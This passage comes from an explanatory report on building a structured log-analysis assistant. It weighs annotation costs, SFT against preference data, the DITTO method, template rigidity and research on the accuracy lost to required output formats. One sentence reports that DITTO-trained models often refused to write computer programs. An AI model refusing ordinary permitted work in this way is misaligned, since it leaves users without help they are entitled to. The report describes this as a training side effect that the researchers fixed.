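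On 5 December 2026, the AITraining.jobs listing page, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, gave a lower median of $50 an hour, based on 3,262 advertised rates. Its companion page, *The AI Training Rate Card*, compares platforms for roles open to US residents. In law, medicine and finance, the best-paying platform advertised $300 an hour and the worst $24. Actual earnings may differ from advertised rates, but a twelvefold spread within one kind of work means that no single figure represents "expert pay".

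A client also pays more than the annotator's wage. According to the investment research firm Sacra, payments to contractors account for 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue. At that share, an annotator who earns $95 an hour costs the client $136 to $158 an hour.

### Costs that a per-item price leaves out

The cost of an item that a developer can actually use is

$$c = \frac{w\,t}{m\,q}$$

Here $w$ is the hourly wage, $t$ is the total number of hours everyone spends on the item, $m$ is the share of the client's payment that reaches the workers, and $q$ is the share of items that pass quality checks.

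Suppose an engineer earns $95 an hour and 65% of the client's payment reaches the engineer. An exemplar that takes 16 minutes then costs about $39, and a comparison that takes 4 minutes costs about $10. For quality control, a second engineer spends 5 minutes checking each exemplar and rejects one in ten. Three engineers judge each pair, and the developer drops the 20% of pairs on which they disagree. Each accepted exemplar now costs about $57 and each accepted comparison about $37, so the cost ratio falls from four to one to roughly three to two. The timings are invented, but the ratio falls whenever comparisons need more repeated judgements than exemplars need checks.

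Repeated judgements show which pairs are close. Bhatia kept only pairs on which at least four of the five people agreed. This filter still lets some noise through, because if two answers are equally good and all five people choose at random, at least four will agree in 12 of the 32 possible outcomes, or 37.5% of the time. Clear guidelines make the judgements themselves less noisy. Bhatia asked participants which response was more helpful, defined as more detailed, practical and directly useful, rather than which they liked. Guidelines for the log assistant would have to specify whether a missing field outweighs a better explanation, or each annotator would decide individually.

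Writing the guidelines and getting annotators to apply them can take weeks. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a small six-week contract for preference data that costs about $500,000. The vendor delivers a batch each week, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches while both sides refine the task. The aim is to see the data improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. A developer with $5,000 can't afford such a contract, but will probably also discard some of the first items.

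Later changes to the format can take more work to apply to comparisons than to exemplars. If the developer renames "Source line" to "Log line", a script can update every exemplar. If the developer splits "Not established" into missing records and untested causes, an engineer has to reread the log for every exemplar. In a comparison, both answers need the new fields, and the original choice between them may no longer hold.

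Changing the base model mainly affects comparison data. Lambert explains that preference data works best when the responses come from a closely related model, because each model has its own patterns of writing. Exemplars do not have this restriction, so they can be reused on a new base model. Lambert also notes that the need for fresh comparisons is not well documented. Raghavendra and colleagues trained both Llama and Qwen models on maths comparisons built from a Llama model's answers and found the same broad trends in both families, so old comparisons may still be useful.

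Prompts also cost money. Raghavendra and colleagues assumed that prompts were already available, but they avoided using the same prompt for both SFT and preference training because doing so had hurt performance in early experiments. A developer who follows them needs a separate set of prompts for each stage.

Computing is cheap compared with annotation. Raghavendra and colleagues trained on 10,000 maths examples in about an hour on a GPU that rented for $1.75 an hour. That works out to roughly $0.0002 per example, although their paper gives $0.00001.

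### Cheaper judgements from models and programs

Both kinds of data cost much less from a model than from human annotators. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each maths exemplar from GPT-4o and about half that, $0.0011, for each of its preference annotations. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated $0.06 for a comparison by the original GPT-4 in 2023, less than a tenth of its estimate for a human comparison.

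Cheap preference labels can be inaccurate, but a better labelling procedure can improve them considerably at almost the same price. *HRLAIF* reports that a simple method of asking GPT-3.5 for preferences was right on only 55.55% of maths judgements. A multi-stage method that first assessed whether the answer was correct raised this to 80.0%, while the average cost of labelling a prompt with nine responses rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. These are old models, and a current model would do better at school maths.

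Lower agreement with people does not always produce a worse trained model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a reward model trained on a model's labels matched people's held-out choices between summaries 74.2% of the time, against 79.3% for one trained on human labels. Yet raters preferred the final summaries to the SFT model's 71% of the time with the model's labels and 73% with human labels. Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, found that DPO did better with a model's preferences than with people's, and that performance did not correlate with the amount or quality of preference data. Their experiments used one dataset and one starting model, so the results don't show that quality is unimportant, but they are a reason to try a small batch of comparisons before ordering a large one.

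A developer can also reserve human effort for the difficult cases. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model labels all the comparisons and people correct a targeted share. When people annotated 6% of the data, targeting made the accuracy gain per annotation 15.9 times as large as random selection did on a dataset of chat responses, and 5.3 times as large on Reddit summaries.

Comparisons that teach only the format do not need human judges. Lambert describes making pairs by prompting a model twice, once with a constraint such as "start each sentence with the letter g" and once without it, then marking the response that follows the constraint as preferred. A developer could do the same with the four-field template and use a program to confirm that each preferred answer has the right labels. Paying people for comparisons makes sense only where the entries in the fields need judgement.

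### Dividing a fixed number of examples

Raghavendra and colleagues carried out more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. For each budget, they used all, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples for SFT and the rest for preference training, which always came after SFT. They mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and repeated the tests on smaller models from the same families. All were base models with at most 10 billion parameters, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

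The four tasks had data from quite different sources:

| Task | Exemplars | Comparisons | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Reddit users' summaries | People's choices between summaries | GPT-4o's preference against a reference summary |
| Helpfulness | Responses that people rated highest | Highest-rated against lowest-rated responses | GPT-4o's preference against a reference response |
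| Instruction following | Synthetic, from the open Tülu 3 collection | Synthetic, from the same collection | Constraints met on IFEval |
| School maths | GPT-4o's solutions with correct answers | A Llama model's solutions, scored by GPT-4o | Accuracy on GSM8K word problems |

Instruction following and maths, the two tasks closest to producing a set structure, both used synthetic data. Only summarisation used exemplars written mainly by people, who were summarising their own Reddit posts without a template or guidelines. The experiments therefore provide little direct evidence about what happens when a developer pays annotators to write structured answers.

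With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone beat the mixtures. As the budget grew, a larger share of comparisons tended to give better results, and three comparisons to one exemplar was often a good split. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with a quarter given to SFT performed about as well as 20,000 with three quarters. But in maths, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone. The main pattern also held with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a preference method that needs only a good or bad label for each response.

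The budgets so far count examples, which treats an exemplar and a comparison as equally expensive. Raghavendra and colleagues also tested price ratios of 10:1, 5:1, 2:1, 1:1 and 1:5, with the exemplar's price first, by recalculating the cost of existing maths and instruction-following runs. For example, a run with 2,500 exemplars and 7,500 comparisons costs 10,000 units at 1:1. At 5:1 it costs 20,000 units, while a run with 10,000 exemplars and no comparisons costs 50,000. At 1:5 the mixed run costs 40,000 units and the exemplar-only run costs 10,000.

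SFT alone was worthwhile only with small budgets or when exemplars were much cheaper than comparisons. For most prices, it was better to start with some SFT and spend more of the remaining money on comparisons. If each comparison needs five judgements, the ratio of exemplar price to comparison price should include all five, and may be closer to 1:1 than the price of a single judgement suggests.

### What happens without SFT

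Spending a larger share of the budget on comparisons helped as long as some exemplars remained. DPO applied directly to the base models improved the smaller ones little or not at all. With enough data, the larger models got better at summarising and following instructions, but improved only modestly in maths.

To find out how much SFT was necessary, Raghavendra and colleagues fixed the budget at 10,000 examples and trained Llama 3.1 8B with 10%, 1% or none of them as exemplars. They tested maths and instruction following, with both DPO and KTO. In maths, they reported that allocating less than 10% of the budget to SFT improved results on benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15–20%. The improvement in instruction following was more gradual.

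They then read 50 maths responses from each model to see whether the format explained the result. The required format was numbered steps followed by the final number on its own line after four hash marks. It appeared in both the training answers and the test-time instructions, so this tested training and prompting together. They checked whether each response had the correct answer, any step-by-step reasoning, and the exact format.

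The base model often answered with a single word or phrase despite the instructions. Training on 10,000 comparisons encouraged it to write steps but did not teach it the exact format, whereas training on 1,000 exemplars and then 9,000 comparisons did. In one sample question, a pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104.

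| Training | Average length of response | Response to the boots question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 289 characters | "$200", with no steps |
| 10,000 comparisons | 568 characters | Numbered lines that repeat the same sum, with no answer |
| 1,000 exemplars | 426 characters | Correct format, wrong answer of $94 |
| 1,000 exemplars, then 9,000 comparisons | 446 characters | Correct format, correct answer |

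The training answers averaged 457 characters, so the two models with SFT had also learned roughly the right length. One question is little evidence of accuracy, but here the exemplars taught the layout, and the model that also had comparisons filled it in correctly.

The sample of 50 is large enough to show that the model has failed to learn the format, but too small to detect small differences in how often the model follows it. If 45 of 50 responses followed the format, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 79% to 96%. A program that reads the answers would work tolerably at 96% but badly at 79%.

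DPO may have failed partly because of how the researchers made the comparisons. A Llama model that had already gone through SFT on 1,000 maths exemplars wrote the responses, so many pairs probably shared the required format. As the previous section explained, DPO provides little direct training on labels that appear in both responses. GPT-4o's scoring guide also put correctness ahead of format. A correct solution earned 5 points in the exact format and 4 if it departed from it, while a wrong solution that followed the format perfectly earned 3. When one response in a pair scored 4 and the other 3, the preferred response was therefore the one with the worse format.

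This also means the maths comparisons depended on 1,000 exemplars that the budget did not count. Even the runs labelled as having no SFT used pairs that could not have been made the same way without SFT. The test gives good evidence that ordinary quality comparisons are a poor way to introduce a format to a base model. It did not cover pairs chosen to contrast good and bad formatting, or a model that already follows most templates when the prompt includes them.

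Lowering β, which lets DPO move the model further from its reference, helped slightly in maths, but SFT remained the better solution.

### How exact the split needs to be

A follow-up paper, *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a developer doesn't have to find the perfect ratio. It used similar tasks, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and budgets of up to 15,000 examples. For most tasks, the splits that scored within 10% of the best split for the same budget covered between 55% and 75% of the possible range.

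This is compatible with the finding that 5,000 well-divided examples can match 20,000 badly divided ones, because extra data brings diminishing returns. Suppose a model's score rises by 3 points each time the data doubles, and the best split scores 80. A split that scores 74 is within the 10% tolerance, but it would need four times as much data to reach 80.

A 10% tolerance is also generous for a format. If the best split yields 99% compliance with the template, a split that yields 90% still counts as near-optimal, although it produces ten times as many failures. Wang and colleagues caution that larger models have wider near-optimal ranges partly because their best scores are higher, so a fixed percentage allows a larger drop.

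Their most practical result is that splits which worked well on a small model usually remained near-optimal on a larger one from the same family, so a developer can compare a few splits cheaply on a small model before training the full one. They also found that the range of acceptable splits widened when exemplars became relatively more expensive, and that the general pattern held for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

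Wang and colleagues left budgets below 5,000 out of their main analysis because the results there were noisy and sometimes got worse with more data. Developers who rely on experts nearly always have budgets below that level. The advice to use SFT alone for fewer than 1,000 examples therefore applies where a single training run is least reliable, so repeating runs with different samples of the data is worthwhile.

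### Getting more from a few exemplars

When each exemplar is expensive, another option is to use a small number of them in a preference objective. DITTO, the method in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, does this in a loop:

1. A person writes a few exemplars, or edits drafts from a model.
2. A short round of SFT on the exemplars produces the first version of the model, which also serves as the fixed reference model.
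3. The current version writes several new responses to each exemplar's prompt.
4. Software forms pairs from an assumed ranking, with the exemplars at the top, the newest version's responses next and the oldest version's at the bottom. In each batch, 70% of the pairs set an exemplar against a response from the current version, 20% set one against a response from an earlier version, and 10% set a later version's response against an earlier one's.
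5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the process returns to step 3.

With four exemplars and ten responses to each prompt, the first round yields 40 pairs between exemplars and model responses without anyone having to judge them. The ranking is only an assumption, since a later version of the model can be worse than an earlier one. In the experiments, performance dipped slightly in the second round before improving.

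The researchers first tested DITTO on 20 writers, ten of emails and blog posts and ten of news articles, using 7 exemplars from each writer. They trained a model for each writer, starting from Mistral 7B Instruct, and asked GPT-4 which of two texts sounded more like that writer. DITTO's average win rate against the other methods was 71.7% for emails and blogs and 82.5% for news, compared with 56.8% and 73.9% for SFT on the same exemplars. However, DITTO came first for only five of the ten email and blog writers.

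Most of the benefit came from the first few exemplars. Compared with training on one exemplar, performance improved by 11.9% with three and 15.4% with seven. Generating new responses during training was also important. In a separate test, generating all the model's responses at the start lowered DITTO's win rate from 70.1% to 57.3%. Replacing the reference model after each round lowered it to 45.8%.

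They also ran a study with 16 people, many of them PhD students. They recruited the participants on Twitter and paid them $30 an hour. Each person wrote only 4 exemplars, two for each of two email tasks, usually by editing drafts from GPT-4. The participants then compared emails for two new tasks without knowing which method had produced them, making 320 judgements in total.

| Method | Win rate |
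|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| SFT on the same exemplars | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the exemplars in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt written by the participant | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with only the task | 27.3% |

In the study described in the first section, DITTO with four exemplars beat DPO with 500 comparisons of the untuned model's outputs, labelled by one of the paper's authors. Comparisons worked better when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the exemplars and then used its new outputs, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500. At 33 seconds each, the pace of Bhatia's participants, 500 comparisons would take more than four and a half hours, whereas writing four emails at ten minutes each would take 40 minutes.

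These results strongly support collecting exemplars when the aim is to match one person's style, but they do not support training by imitation alone. DITTO trains mainly with DPO, and models that only imitated the same exemplars did worse. None of the tests measured whether a response followed a template, so a developer would have to test whether the advantage carries over to fields such as "Source line". In such a field, a sampled answer may already be correct and so should not count as inferior to the exemplar.

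Training with DITTO on seven exemplars took about 15 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for SFT. The DITTO-trained models also lost some of their general ability, and often refused to write computer programs. The researchers avoided this by keeping the changes from DITTO training in a separate set of added parameters, which they switched off for unrelated requests.

### Two budgets of $5,000

The number of items a budget buys can determine the choice of method before the ratio does. Suppose a developer has $5,000 and wants three comparisons for every exemplar. The first column below uses old prices from the research literature. The second uses invented expert prices, which match the earlier calculation of about 16 minutes for an exemplar and 4 minutes for a judgement.

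| | Old crowd prices | Invented expert prices |
|---|---|---|
| One exemplar | $1.00 | $40 |
| One comparison | $0.67 | $10 |
| One exemplar and three comparisons | $3.01 | $70 |
| Exemplars in the mixture | About 1,660 | About 71 |
| Comparisons in the mixture | About 4,980 | About 214 |
| Share of the money spent on exemplars | 33% | 57% |
| Exemplars if the developer buys nothing else | 5,000 | 125 |

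At the old prices, the mixture has more than 6,600 items, well inside the range where Raghavendra and colleagues found that adding comparisons helped. It has enough exemplars to teach the format and enough comparisons to work on the entries' quality.

At expert prices, the same money buys about 285 items, in the range where SFT alone did best. That test used equal numbers of examples, though, whereas here the choice is between 125 exemplars and a mixture with more than twice as many items. The lower price of comparisons therefore makes the mixture somewhat more attractive than the threshold of 1,000 implies. But the $10 price covers only one judge per comparison. With three judges and the other quality checks described earlier, the mixture shrinks to about 30 exemplars and 89 comparisons.

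At expert prices, exemplars are the safer purchase for the log assistant. The developer could commission about 90 for $3,600 and keep $1,400 for corrections and changes to the template. If adding a new field took an engineer 5 minutes per exemplar, at about $146 an hour including the vendor's share, updating all 90 would cost roughly $1,100. The developer could later use the same exemplars in a method like DITTO without further annotation. A set of 1,000 items with one exemplar for every three comparisons would cost $17,500, even with only one judge for each pair.

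## Designing the template: how much to fix and where the reasoning goes

Developers should settle the template before they pay for exemplars, because adding a field later means editing every exemplar. They need to decide how much of the response to fix and whether the model reasons before it answers. Experiments suggest that a template with a few fields reduces a capable model's accuracy little or not at all when the reasoning comes first, but that a long template can reduce it a lot. However, nearly all of these experiments tested formats requested in the prompt, so the results may not hold for a model trained on the format.

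### From suggested headings to stored text

Templates differ in how much they leave to the model. The log assistant could use any of these:

| Degree of rigidity | Example | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested headings | "Cover the answer, the evidence and any gaps" | The wording, the order and whether to use a heading at all |
| Required fields | All four labels, in a set order | The content of every field |
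| Fixed value lists | Confidence must be High, Medium or Low | Which value to choose |
| Stored text with gaps | "Line __ of the log records that __." | The words in the gaps |

One template can mix fixed lists and free-text fields. A fixed list for "Confidence" stops the model from writing "fairly sure" in one answer and "likely" in the next, but no list could cover everything a log leaves out, so "Not established" has to accept free text. A fixed list also needs an option for when nothing else on it applies. If the software accepts only line numbers in the "Source line" field, the model must cite a line even when no entry answers the question, so the developer should allow "None" as well.

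Stored text is the most rigid option. In *TempLM*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2022) used a language model to produce the stored sentences. They fine-tuned BART, an early model, to describe restaurants from a table of facts. They then replaced the facts in BART's descriptions with field names, so that "Aromi is a Chinese restaurant" became "[name] is a [food] restaurant". They kept the sentences to which BART gave a high probability for many different restaurants. To describe a new restaurant, the system fills in the candidate sentences and picks the most probable one.

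The researchers tested both systems on 54 unfamiliar combinations, such as a McDonald's in Central Park near a Subway. BART's own descriptions were unfaithful to the facts 83% of the time (it wrote that Central Park was a restaurant), while the stored sentences never were. The stored sentences did lose some fluency, scoring 61.5 for overlap with human-written descriptions on ordinary restaurant data, against 66.2 for BART. Current models are much stronger than BART, so the 83% is of historical interest, but stored sentences still have the advantage that kept them faithful in this test, which is that a sound one can add nothing to its fixed words except the facts supplied to it. That works when the facts are already in a table, but it helps less with a log entry that someone has to interpret.

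People also found it hard to write good templates. Zhang and colleagues gave ten volunteers from a computer science department about 200 example biographies and 30 minutes each to write templates for short biographies. The volunteers typically read only 5 to 20 of the examples, and some missed the less common cases. The text produced from their templates was less like the reference biographies than the text produced from the extracted templates. Someone designing the log assistant's template should therefore first sort through a large sample of technicians' questions, including the rare ones.

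### When stored text helps a trained model

Ragsdale and Boppana (2026), in *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models*, trained models to fill the gaps in stored text. Their models imitate a computer's command line without running any commands, which is useful for decoy systems that attackers can explore safely. If the stored pieces are $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_k$ and the gaps are $s_0, \ldots, s_k$, the complete output is

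$$y = s_0\,\tau_1\,s_1\,\tau_2 \cdots \tau_k\,s_k$$

For a command that prints a file's size, the stored pieces might be "size=" and a line break. The model writes "128" between them and leaves the gaps before and after them empty. The researchers extracted the stored pieces from 18.7 million recorded outputs by keeping the text that all outputs of the same kind of command shared. A separate model chooses a template after seeing only the command. It can choose an empty template, in which case the main model writes the whole output.

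They trained five small models (60 to 600 million parameters) both to fill gaps and to write complete outputs, which let them compare the two approaches without changing a model's parameters. The scores below measure similarity to the real output, where 1 means identical text.

| Characters left for the model to write | Model writes everything | Template chosen from the command | Best available template |
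|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.799 | 0.900 | 0.998 |
| 1–16 | 0.855 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| 17–64 | 0.783 | 0.870 | 0.935 |
| 65–256 | 0.827 | 0.843 | 0.872 |
| 257 or more | 0.790 | 0.765 | 0.772 |

Stored text helped when there was little left to write, but hurt slightly when there was a lot left. The score over all outputs rose only from 0.789 to 0.808, because many outputs shared little text with any template. It rose from 0.742 to 0.879 where a template covered between half and three quarters of the output.

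The right-hand column assumes a perfect choice of template, so the gap between it and the middle column shows the effect of imperfect choices. The selector picked a template that conflicted with the real output about 4% of the time. Ragsdale and Boppana point out that choosing the wrong stored text is worse than choosing the empty template unnecessarily, because the wrong text puts words in the response that the model cannot revise, while the empty template only gives the model less help.

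In the log assistant, a stored sentence such as "The cause was __" would make the model name a cause even if the log recorded none. Stored text is safer for short factual questions, such as when a pump last had a new seal, and the model can write freely when no stored text fits.

### What a required format costs

The format tax is the accuracy lost when a model must answer in a specific format instead of free text. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) drew attention to it by reporting that models reasoned worse in formats such as JSON, even with only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. This could happen because the format instruction changes how the model works through a problem, or because constrained decoding distorts its choice of tokens.

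When constrained decoding blocks some tokens, the probabilities of the rest scale up:

$$p_{\mathrm{constrained}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is valid}]$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, and the last factor is 1 if the format permits it and 0 otherwise. Suppose that after "Source line:" the model gives "Line" a probability of 90%, "23" 6% and "19" 4%, because it would normally go on to write "Line 19", which is correct. If the software permits only digits, the probabilities become 60% for "23" and 40% for "19". The model is now more likely to cite the wrong line, although it would probably have cited the right one without the constraint.

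To separate the two effects, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, gave ten models maths problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. They compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX that had a reasoning field followed by an answer field. In some runs they only requested the format, and in others they also enforced it with constrained decoding. They accepted correct answers even when the format was broken, so the scores measure reasoning rather than format compliance.

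| Model | Free-form accuracy (%) | Change when requested (points) | Change when also enforced (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
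| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their average accuracy was 61.5% in free form, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it. The request therefore accounts for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost. Describing the format in more detail and adding worked examples to the prompt did not close the gap.

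On these figures, constrained decoding has a small downside and does not improve accuracy, but it raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. This matters when another program reads the answers, because a correct answer in a broken format may be useless. If we roughly assume that validity and correctness are independent, about 32% of responses were both valid and correct without constrained decoding, and about 51% with it.

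*Format Matters*, by Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues, tested 13 open-weight models on tasks where a model labels parts of a sentence. The choice between JSON, XML and simple key–value pairs could change F1 by 2 to 46 points, and no single format was consistently the worst. A developer who is free to choose the syntax should therefore try more than one.

### Why reasoning first recovers the loss

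The loss in accuracy seems to be connected with response length. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of structured responses were shorter than the free-form response to the same question, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Correct answers turned wrong most often where the format had shortened or lengthened the response the most, and at those extremes more than 40% did.

This does not prove that shortening a response causes the error. Hard questions get long free-form answers, which can shorten the most and may be the most likely to go wrong on a second attempt anyway. The models also sampled tokens at random and answered each question once, so some answers would have changed on a second run even without a format. About 24% of correct free-form answers became wrong when the prompt requested a format, which alone would lower accuracy by roughly 15 points. The net loss was only about 4 points,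 so many wrong answers must have become right.

Stronger evidence comes from changing when the model reasons. In a two-pass method, the model first answers in free text with no mention of a format, and a second call rewrites the answer in the template. Compared with writing in the format directly, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in 2. Extended thinking, where the model reasons in a hidden scratchpad before responding, improved accuracy in 43 combinations and worsened it in 11. The two-pass method is less likely to reduce accuracy but uses roughly twice as many tokens.

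The second pass also worked better for prose. A model judge scored responses to 500 writing tasks, and asking for LaTeX lowered Qwen3 32B's score by 6.8 points out of 100. With a second pass, the score fell by only 0.5 points. Extended thinking did not close the gap on writing tasks and sometimes widened it. The scores barely changed when the researchers removed the LaTeX commands before judging, so the writing itself had become worse. This matters for the log assistant because two of its four fields contain prose.

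A required format can also improve reasoning by making the model reason before it answers. In free form, OLMo 3.1 32B guessed on 16% of the logic puzzles without any working, and a required reasoning field prevented this. Nemotron 3 Nano often opened its free-form answers with a table and filled it in before working through the clues, whereas JSON made it reason first. Reasoning first also has theoretical support. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no tokens for reasoning, can solve only problems that need a fixed number of parallel steps.

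The three newer closed models scored almost as well when the prompt requested a format, so structured output does not have to lower scores. Their developers have not published enough to show whether special training explains this, but results from GPT-5.4 nano hint that it may. When software enforced JSON, the model's scores stayed close to its free-form results, but enforced XML cut its maths accuracy by 59 points. It filled the XML answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The researchers suspect that its training in structured output focused on JSON and did not carry over to XML.

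### Long schemas and short token limits

Fan (2026), *Capacity, Not Format*, found much larger losses when it tested Claude and GPT models on 100 of the hardest problems in a competition maths dataset. One prompt only asked the model to think step by step. Another contained a 1,774-character JSON schema, a description of the required fields and what each may contain. The schema required the model to restate the problem, classify it, list the known values, describe likely mistakes, verify every step and suggest an alternative method before giving the final answer.

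Such detailed instructions might lower accuracy in any format, so Fan wrote a control prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose under headings.

| Model | Step by step (%) | Detailed prose (%) | Detailed JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The extra analysis lowered Haiku's score by 8.0 points, and putting it in JSON lowered it by another 28.2. Fan argues that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity. This would mean that Sonnet had capacity to spare and the other two models did not, although Haiku was just as accurate as Sonnet without the schema. Fan's evidence for the difference in capacity is that Haiku needed a median of 665 tokens to solve the same problems, compared with 94 for Sonnet.

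Truncation is a simpler explanation for most of Haiku's loss. Fan cut off every response at 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses reached that limit. Nearly all of those were wrong, because the final answer was the last field and truncated responses usually didn't reach it. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku's JSON accuracy rose to 84.0%, above the 80.7% it scored with detailed prose under the original limit. There is therefore little sign that JSON syntax itself did much harm, though a fair comparison would also need the prose prompt at the higher limit.

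GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, never reached the limit, and raising it improved the model's score only from 34% to 36%. When Fan required valid JSON but no particular fields, the model scored 51%. It scored lowest, at 10%, when it had to submit the answer directly as input to another program, which in practice left no written reasoning.

Sonnet's performance may be less steady than the table suggests. In later runs it scored 60% and 63% with the long schema, while its results in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service. Even if that is right, a developer using the same service would have had the same drop. The larger Claude Opus 4.7 also did slightly worse in JSON on a harder maths test, falling from 96.2% to 91.0%, but the difference is 7 problems out of 133 and could be chance.

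Fan also tested delayed formatting, in which the model solves the problem in ordinary language and then converts its solution to JSON in the same response. This recovered most of the accuracy both models had lost, raising Haiku's from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%.

However, the delayed prompt asked for a much shorter JSON structure than the original one, so the timing was not the only change. Fan's test of schemas of different lengths shows how much this could matter:

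| Required fields | Haiku 4.5 (%) | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4o-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 56.3 | 59.0 |
| Answer | 89.7 | 17.0 | 53.7 |
| Reasoning, answer | 90.3 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| Approach, steps, answer | 86.0 | 54.3 | 47.1 |
| Full schema | 55.3 | 42.3 | 36.3 |

Haiku already scored 86.0% with the three-part schema and no delay, so a shorter schema could explain its whole recovery. GPT-4o-mini scored only 47.1% with that schema, so reasoning first probably helped it. GPT-4o's fall to 17.0% shows how badly a model can perform when an answer-only format leaves it no room to reason.

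### Why the two studies disagree about Haiku 4.5

Haiku 4.5 did slightly better in JSON than in free form in one study and lost 36 points in the other. The set-ups were very different:

| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 500 of mixed difficulty | 100 of the hardest |
| Required fields | Reasoning, answer | 25 kinds of entry in seven parts |
| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 |
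| Haiku in free form | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| Haiku in JSON, requested only | 92.9% | 52.5% |

Many entries in Fan's schema repeat, with four for each known value and seven for each step. A problem with three known values, one unknown and five steps needs 61 entries, and the prompt requires the model to fill in every one.

In Fan's results, Haiku's score collapsed only when a long schema was combined with a short token limit. On the same hard problems, Haiku scored 90.3% with a two-field schema, close to what Lee and colleagues found, and it recovered to 84.0% with the full schema once it had enough tokens. The difficulty of the problems was therefore not enough to cause the collapse. For Haiku, this counts against Fan's suggestion that closed models look immune in other studies because the tasks are too easy for them.

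### When a format makes no measurable difference

Some researchers doubt that the format matters much. Will Kurt repeated the experiments from *Let Me Speak Freely?* on the same datasets, found that structured output improved the results, and blamed the original losses on prompts that were not comparable. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore matched their prompts closely. They gave GPT-4o eight reasoning tasks and asked for responses in free text, JSON, XML or YAML. Each response again had only a reasoning part and an answer. The format had no statistically significant effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

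The 48 scenarios are 24 pairings of a task with a format, each tested at two significance levels. An effect appeared in two pairings at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one, and in three at the 10% level, where chance would produce about two. These few effects are therefore weak evidence. One of the three was an improvement, from 94.0% to 97.7% on a task of joining the last letters of words.

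The format may still do harm even where no significant effect was found, though. In a task about running computer systems, GPT-4o scored 25.0% in free text and 33.0% in JSON, and the difference was not statistically significant. A loss large enough to matter to a developer could therefore also fail to reach significance. Smaller models were more sensitive, with effects in 7 of 24 scenarios, and on some tasks they produced the requested format less than half the time. The GPT-4o result agrees with Fan's, where a two-field schema left the model's accuracy about the same.

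Accuracy tests can also miss a change in the variety of answers. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that when models answered open requests, such as "Name a tree", in a data format instead of prose, the average surprisal of their answers fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Surprisal is higher for rarer answers. Only six models changed significantly when considered individually, but all six moved towards the most common answer. This is no problem for a line number, but it could be for "Not established", where a model can always use a stock phrase.

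### What training might change

These studies of the format tax all request or enforce a format. None trains a model on a template and compares its accuracy before and after, and that comparison seems to be missing from the published research. Ragsdale and Boppana did train their models, but they measured how closely the text matched a real output, not how well the models reasoned.

Training could reduce the loss, because a model that has learned a template needs no long instructions and leaves constrained decoding less to block. In the earlier example, the model was likely to write "Line" after "Source line:". If SFT had raised the probability of "19", the correct number, to 90% and left 6% for "23" and 4% for "Line", blocking "Line" would bring "19" to about 94%.

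Training could also make the loss harder to undo, because a developer can delete an instruction from a prompt but has to train the model again to remove a habit. If every exemplar opens with "Answer:", the model learns to answer first, even on questions it would have worked through in free form.

A developer can measure the effect of the labels without any new annotation. A script strips the labels from a copy of each existing exemplar, leaving the same content as plain paragraphs. The developer then trains one copy of the model on the labelled exemplars and another on the unlabelled ones, and gives both models the same test questions.

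### A better order for the log assistant

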